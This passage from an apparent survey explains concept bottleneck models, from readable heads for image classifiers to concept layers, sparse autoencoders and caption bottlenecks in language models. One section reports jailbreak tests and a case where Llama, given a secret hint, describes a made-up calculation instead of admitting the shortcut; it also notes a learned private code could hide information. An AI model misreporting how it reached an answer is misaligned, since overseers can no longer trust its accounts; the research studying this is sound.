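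The rules need not be linear. In another version, a search program looks for a formula built from operations that the user has approved. De Santis and colleagues compared these formulas with small deep networks in the same role:

| Rules | Pendulum position, average error | Size | Word problems, average error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks | 0.46 | 706 | 1.05 | 3,592 |
| Formulas with +, − | 3.80 | 3 | 2.73 | 4 |
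| Formulas with +, −, × | 2.12 | 19 | 1.29 | 24 |
| Formulas with sines, powers and others | 0.46 | 6 | 1.36 | 24 |

Size is the number of symbols in the written-out rules. For the pendulum, the program found essentially the correct formula, $8\sin(\theta) + 10$, which has six symbols and did as well as rules with 706. A user who does not know trigonometry would have to accept a longer formula with more than four times the error. On the arithmetic word problems, the deep networks kept a small advantage. Across all the datasets, deep heads were seldom the best choice when both size and accuracy counted. Some of the tasks have a short true formula, which favours this method, but a diagnosis may not have one.

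Logical rules are even easier to read. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (2024), each rule marks each concept as required, forbidden or irrelevant. A network selects a rule, and the program evaluates it by ordinary logic. People can correct the rules as well as the concept values, for instance by changing "black wings" from required to irrelevant.

However, a single wrong concept value breaks a rule. If a detector gets each concept right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, a rule that requires ten concepts has all its inputs right for 74 percent of images, and a rule that requires 112 has them right for only 3 percent. De Santis and colleagues observed this failure in logical heads, which did well with small concept sets but had an error close to 100 percent on tasks with more than 100 concepts. A linear head is less sensitive to such mistakes because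 one wrong value changes only one contribution to the score.

### Whether part of an explanation is worth having

Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) object in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that research on named units concentrates on making the concepts understandable, while the step from concepts to answer "often remains a black box". For high-stakes decisions, they recommend interpretable models over black boxes with added explanations.

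One of their reasons applies directly when the detector and the head are both deep networks. When an explanation looks wrong, it is hard to tell whether the model made a mistake or the explanation misdescribes the model. If a knee gets a severe grade and a strange value for "bone spur", the detector may have misread the x-ray, or the two networks may be using that value for something else.

Rudin and colleagues criticise saliency maps by comparing them to an estate agent who tells a client that a price depends on the roof and the garden, without saying how. A better agent shows the calculation. A list of concepts in front of a deep head leaves out the same information. The radiologist learns which ten findings went into the grade but not how any of them affected it.

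They prefer fully readable models mainly for tabular data. For images, they accept deep networks with understandable intermediate steps, and cite the 2020 bottleneck as one that gains interpretability without losing accuracy. They say a linear head may be too simple, and suggest additive curves or trees instead. They also say a black box may be good enough for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, or when people can check and change the output.

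Even when the detector and the head are both deep networks, a radiologist can compare the displayed value for "bone spur" with the x-ray without knowing anything about the head. People can also intervene by changing the values in the concept layer. Koh and colleagues argue that finding a concept inside an ordinary network does not make this possible, because it is unclear how to change the network's internal values so that only that concept changes. Laguna and colleagues later found a way to make such edits, though the network sometimes needed further training before the edits helped. A deep head does not prevent intervention, and on knee x-rays, corrections worked better with one.

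Corrections can also locate a fault. If entering the true concept values fixes a wrong answer, the fault was in the detector; otherwise it is in the head or in the list of concepts. This test is less conclusive after joint training, because the head may have adapted to concept values that differ from their labels.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the reader's purpose is clear. Barbiero and colleagues list several purposes, including debugging a model, controlling it, verifying its decisions and predicting its output. Spotting a misread x-ray requires only that the values represent the concepts they are named after. Predicting how the model will treat a new combination of findings also requires knowing the head's rule. Ruling out a hidden shortcut requires all three conditions, which cannot be established without extensive testing when the detector and the head are both deep networks.

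A readable head is also much easier to obtain than a readable detector. Rudin and colleagues see no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and Barbiero and colleagues call the trade-off an artefact of model design. For heads, the evidence largely supports them. Curves, short formulas and small mixtures of linear rules often matched deep heads in accuracy, and in the knee task even a linear head was about as accurate as a deep one until someone corrected concepts. No comparable result exists for detectors that work on photographs. Limiting each bird concept to a small patch of the photograph removed much of the information about species, and the units still did not reliably respond to the right part of the bird.

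## Concept layers and written bottlenecks in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary. A bird classifier makes one prediction per photograph, and one list of concept values can explain it. But a language model makes 200 predictions to write a 200-token reply, and each is a choice among tens of thousands of candidates.

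The last step of an ordinary language model is already linear. Its many layers turn the text into a list of numbers $h$, and the score for token $y$ is

$$\ell_y = h \cdot W_y$$

where $W_y$ holds that token's weights. A designer who puts a concept layer just before this step gets a linear head, but nobody can read it as a whole. With 33,732 concepts and 100,281 tokens, the sizes in the largest model discussed below, there are about 3.4 billion concept-token pairs. The weights also give the effect of an edit on the current prediction only. Once the model has written a token, that token becomes input to the deep layers, so changing one concept value can alter the rest of the reply in ways that no weight shows.

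The concept list is a bigger problem for language models. Radiologists can nearly define an arthritis grade with ten findings, but nobody can list all the properties that determine the next word of an arbitrary text. These include grammar, spelling and a name that came up three sentences earlier. Designers therefore let unnamed information through the bottleneck, have the model learn further concepts, or replace the list with sentences.

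### A few named units beside an unnamed layer

Text classification avoids most of these difficulties because the output is a single label. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers from RoBERTa, a pretrained text network. (This is a different Sun from the one who scored classes with a fixed table.) RoBERTa and a layer of 208 to 476 concepts form the detector, and the head is linear and sparse. ChatGPT proposed concepts for each class, and another network scored how well each training text matched each concept.

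Sun and colleagues then "corrected" these scores by setting a text's score to zero for every concept that belonged to a class other than the text's own. On Yelp reviews, this raised accuracy from 93.1 to 98.1 percent, compared with 97.8 percent for an ordinary network. But the correction ties each concept to a class, as VLG-CBM's labels do, so a unit for a complaint such as "overpriced" can partly learn to detect bad reviews in general.

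Removing the "overpriced" unit changed the model's classification of 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 percent of these reviews described something as overpriced. In the other 21 percent, the unit may have responded to some other sign of a bad review. Human raters scored how well concept names matched the texts that activated them most, and the average was 4.12 out of 5, but these texts are each unit's clearest examples.

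Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights to generate text. The named concepts were just the dataset's class labels, such as world, sport, business and technology news. Four concept units cannot determine the next word, so the model also has a layer of unnamed units beside them, and the final linear layer takes both as input. The unnamed units have to carry most of the information required to write a sentence.

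It can also carry the topic, which would make the named units superfluous. To discourage this, a linear classifier tries to predict the concept from the unnamed layer during training, and the unnamed layer learns to defeat it. The layer's penalty is

$$\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives concept $k$. The penalty is lowest when all the probabilities are equal, which means that the classifier can only guess.

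Sun and colleagues tested whether the concept units influence what the model writes. They set one unit to 100 and the others to 0, let the model write, and had another network classify the text. If the units had no influence, the success rate averaged over the classes would be one divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | No influence | Without the adversarial classifier | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
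| Film reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 57% | 82% |
| Yelp reviews, 2 classes | 50% | 69% | 95% |
| News, 4 classes | 25% | 52% | 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 classes | 7% | 21% | 76% |

The units detected concepts about equally well in both versions (94.2 and 94.4 percent on news). Without the adversarial classifier, the units still detected the topic accurately but had much less control over the generated text.

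The separation can't be complete, because if the unnamed layer makes the word "goalkeeper" likely, it contains information that the text is about sport. A linear classifier also misses information that a linear layer can't read, though this matters less here because the final layer is linear too.

### Named, discovered and residual parts

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs that has 8 billion weights and uses a far longer list of 33,732 named concepts. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens and writes in blocks of 64 tokens.

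Nobody could label the training text by hand. A language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and a language model named the clusters. A smaller network then labelled about 11 billion passages, most of them roughly 150 tokens long. These labels do not say which words express the concept. If $k_t$ is the concept's value at token $t$, training compares the label with

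$$1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

taken over the passage's hidden tokens. A value of only 0.01 at each of 100 hidden tokens gives 0.63, so the model can go a long way towards matching a label without locating the concept anywhere.

The detector consists of the deep network and two small heads that compute concept values. Each concept has its own learned direction, and the model splits $h$ into three parts:

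$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The named part $\hat{k}$ is a weighted sum of the directions of the named concepts. The discovered part $\hat{u}$ is the same kind of sum over about 100,000 further concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is what remains. Since the final layer is linear, every token's score splits exactly into contributions from these three parts.

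The residual is defined as $h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so the three parts always add up to the original $h$. In use, the final layer therefore receives the same input as it would without the split, unless someone edits a concept, and no information is lost. Any bottleneck has to come from training, which randomly drops the residual so that the model learns not to depend on it. Madsen and colleagues considered removing the residual altogether, but this made the model much less capable than they could accept.

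They measure the concepts' share of a prediction as

$$\frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}$$

For Steerling-8B, the average concept share is 0.876, which leaves about 0.12 for the residual. This share combines named and discovered concepts, so the named ones could contribute very little. For example, the share is 0.9 whether the named, discovered and residual contributions are 8, 1 and 1 or 1, 8 and 1. Training also pushes the discovered part to match everything in $h$ that the true named concepts leave out.

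Large contributions can also cancel each other. Suppose the named part adds 10 to a score, the discovered part subtracts 9 and the residual adds 2. Measured by absolute size, the concepts' share is 19/21, or 0.90, yet the residual supplies 2 of the net 3 points.

Madsen and colleagues tested the concept names with human annotators. For each concept, they listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label. Nine annotators saw only these word lists for 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases and judged 17 percent incoherent. In a second, blind round covering 34 concepts, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words. The machine-written names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts got 2.72 or less.

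These ratings concern the labelled passages, not the units in Steerling-8B. In a separate test of Steerling-8B itself, a language model rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens whose scores that concept raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, although training did not directly reward this match.

Interventions worked less well at first. Near the end of the main training run, Madsen and colleagues added concept directions to the model's internal layers while it generated text. On a scale from 0 to 2, the target concept's presence in the text scored 1.07, against 0.91 when they described the concept in the prompt instead. But writing quality scored 0.97, against 1.59 with the prompt, and about a third of concepts never became active at any strength. Training had not included such additions up to that point, so a later training stage introduced them. The exact arithmetic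 of the three parts does not apply to this kind of edit, because the added direction passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the concept layer.

Even an edit at the linear last step can have side effects. Subtracting the concept "academic and commercial publishing" lowers the scores of publishing words, but it also raises the scores of every token with a negative weight for that concept, including "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only the positive contributions.

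Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times more computing power. In a comparison of smaller models trained with and without the concept layer, those with the layer predicted less well, but the gap did not grow with scale.

### Adding chosen concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Steerling-8B needed concept labels throughout its training. For a finished model, a developer can train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations $v$ of one layer as a much longer list $z$ with few nonzero entries and then rebuilds them:

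$$z = \sigma\big(E(v - b)\big), \qquad \hat{v} = Dz + b$$

$E$ and $D$ are matrices, $b$ is a list of constants, and $\sigma$ keeps only the strong entries. Nobody chooses in advance what these features mean.

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on CLIP's image network. This network supplies the visual input to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They scored each feature for interpretability and steerability. The interpretability score measures how well the feature matches the closest phrase on a list of 1,197 concepts. To measure steerability, they showed LLaVA a white image, forced the feature to a high value and asked what the image showed. The score was higher when LLaVA's one-word answer was closer to the feature's assigned name.

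Only 18.8 percent of the features were above average in both interpretability and steerability. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49 percent were also above average in steerability, compared with 41 percent of the rest. A feature's clear meaning is therefore only weak evidence that changing it will have the expected effect.

The autoencoder had more features than there were concepts, but some concepts still had no feature. It had a feature for 96 percent of the phrases on the list of 1,197, but for only 55 percent of a list of 7,827 phrases related to ImageNet, the collection it had trained on.

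Kulkarni and colleagues remove the features with the lowest combined scores and add a linear layer with one unit for each concept that the user wants but the remaining features lack. They train the new units to match their concepts and help rebuild the activations. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where several of the researchers work, the concepts chosen for experimental data could be physical states or structures.

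On average, interpretability rose by 32.1 percent and steerability by 14.5 percent. Some of this increase probably comes from removing the lowest-scoring features, which by itself raises the average. The detector is CLIP plus a linear layer, and the head is deep because it consists of a linear decoder followed by LLaVA's language model. The remaining features still carry information that nobody named beforehand.

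### A concept list for a second model to read

A bottleneck can also be outside the model that people want to understand. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) leave that model unchanged and train a second system to answer questions about it using only a short list of concepts drawn from the first model's activations.

The model under study is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 15, it has 4,096 activations $a$ for each token of its input. A linear encoder compares them with 32,768 learned directions, keeps the 16 highest values and sets the others to zero:

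$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\, \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small set of trainable weights added, receives $a'$ and a question, such as whether the assistant assumes that the user is a woman, but not the original activations. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its list has to be useful for many questions.

The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. Llama reads 32 tokens, the encoder compresses its activations for the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about its users, such as their employment or marital status.

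The encoder is simple only from layer 15 onwards, because Llama's earlier layers compute its input activations. The decoder is as deep as Llama, so a reader can inspect only the list.

The concepts aren't named in advance, so a program collects the passages that activate each one most, and a language model writes a description from them. A second model then uses only the description to predict how strongly new passages will activate the concept, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. Huang and colleagues scored 400 random concepts this way. The scores were better than those of sparse autoencoders trained on the same text when there was little training data, but autoencoders with 50 active features scored higher with more data.

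A concept's description can be far from its role. In one case, the system message describes the user as having "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asks about hormonal imbalances. The relevant concepts on the list are described in terms of the names "Jeff" and "Luis", neither of which appears in the conversation. The decoder can learn to treat such concepts as signs of a male user, but a person who took the descriptions literally would be puzzled.

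The list can also hold a lot of hidden information. The choice of 16 concepts from 32,768 can carry about 196 bits per token, even if their values carry no information. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so one list could in principle encode 11 tokens. Because the encoder and decoder train together, they could learn a private code, and sparsity alone does not rule this out.

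In practice, the list still loses useful information. Huang and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions, and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt presented the request as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action half the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30 percent. But when the prompt hid the request in a three-person word game, the decoder did more than three times as well with the full activations as with the list, even though it had trained on lists.

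In another test, Llama received a "top-secret" hint with the answer to a question about a large prime number. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to describe a clever but made-up calculation. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, and it was again most reliable with the full activations. With 16 concepts per token, the decoder began to reveal the hint only after training on 72 million tokens.

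The list is most useful for checking a surprising answer. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, its refusals usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers mentioned legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts and responsibility. But the same description also covers full stops and references to future events, so the concept might be active on many harmless prompts too. Without a comparison with harmless prompts, the match is weak evidence.

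The evidence is better for the explanation of an arithmetic mistake, Llama's frequent claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When the decoder was asked what else Llama was considering, about 30 percent of its answers included times and dates, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90 percent of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing Llama's date neurons corrects the error. Because that experiment changed Llama itself, it provides causal evidence that date concepts contribute to the error, which agreement between the concept list and the decoder's answers cannot provide.

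### Captions between two deep networks

If concept descriptions can mislead, a designer might use plain sentences as the bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), the vision-language model Qwen3-VL writes several captions for each image, prompted to describe features such as colour, shape and markings. A program replaces class names and broader category names with phrases like "the object". RoBERTa then predicts the class from the captions alone.

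Both the detector and the head are deep networks, but the head receives no image features. The captioner is also frozen, so the two networks cannot learn a shared code. For these reasons, Cagliyan and colleagues call the design leakage-free by construction.

That conclusion is too strong, because words in a caption can carry information beyond their ordinary meanings. If the captioner tends to write "sleek" for one species of gull and "slender" for another with the same shape, RoBERTa can learn from these captions to tell the species apart by the choice of word. The captioner may also recognise a cardinal and mention its black mask because cardinals have one, even if the photograph doesn't show it. Deleting the word "cardinal" would leave this clue to the species in the caption.

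The captions classify 76.9 percent of the birds correctly. In an earlier audit, the best classifier using only crowdworkers' attribute labels for each photograph reached 37.5 percent. Captions can describe details the labels omit, but some of the difference could come from the captioner recognising the species. On flowers, the captions reach 84.2 percent, compared with 94 percent or more for the image-based bottlenecks that Cagliyan and colleagues list.

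To find the phrases that matter, they delete a phrase $p$ from a caption $c$ and record how far the score $z_y$ of the correct class falls:

$$\Delta(p) = \max\big(0,\; z_y(c) - z_y(c \setminus p)\big)$$

Unlike contributions in a linear head, these numbers do not add up to the score. For example, if a caption contains both "black mask" and "dark patch around the face", deleting either one alone may have little effect, although deleting both would change the answer.

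GPT-3.5 judged 92 percent of the resulting bird phrases to be associated with the right species, compared with 86 percent for VLG-CBM's concepts. This does not test whether the phrases fit the photograph. Cagliyan and colleagues also took the 20 classes with the most errors and added the top phrase for the correct class to each caption. Accuracy on birds rose from 41.7 to 55.5 percent. The classifier evidently responds to these phrases, but they were chosen using the correct answer, and code words that mean nothing to a human reader would have worked equally well.

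A more direct test would replace words with synonyms, or have people write captions for the same photographs. If the classifier relies on what the words mean, its accuracy should hardly change.

A model's written reasoning is a weaker bottleneck than these captions because the layers that compute the answer also use the model's internal activations, which carry information that bypasses the text. Madsen and colleagues add that training does not require the written reasons to match the computation that produces the answer.
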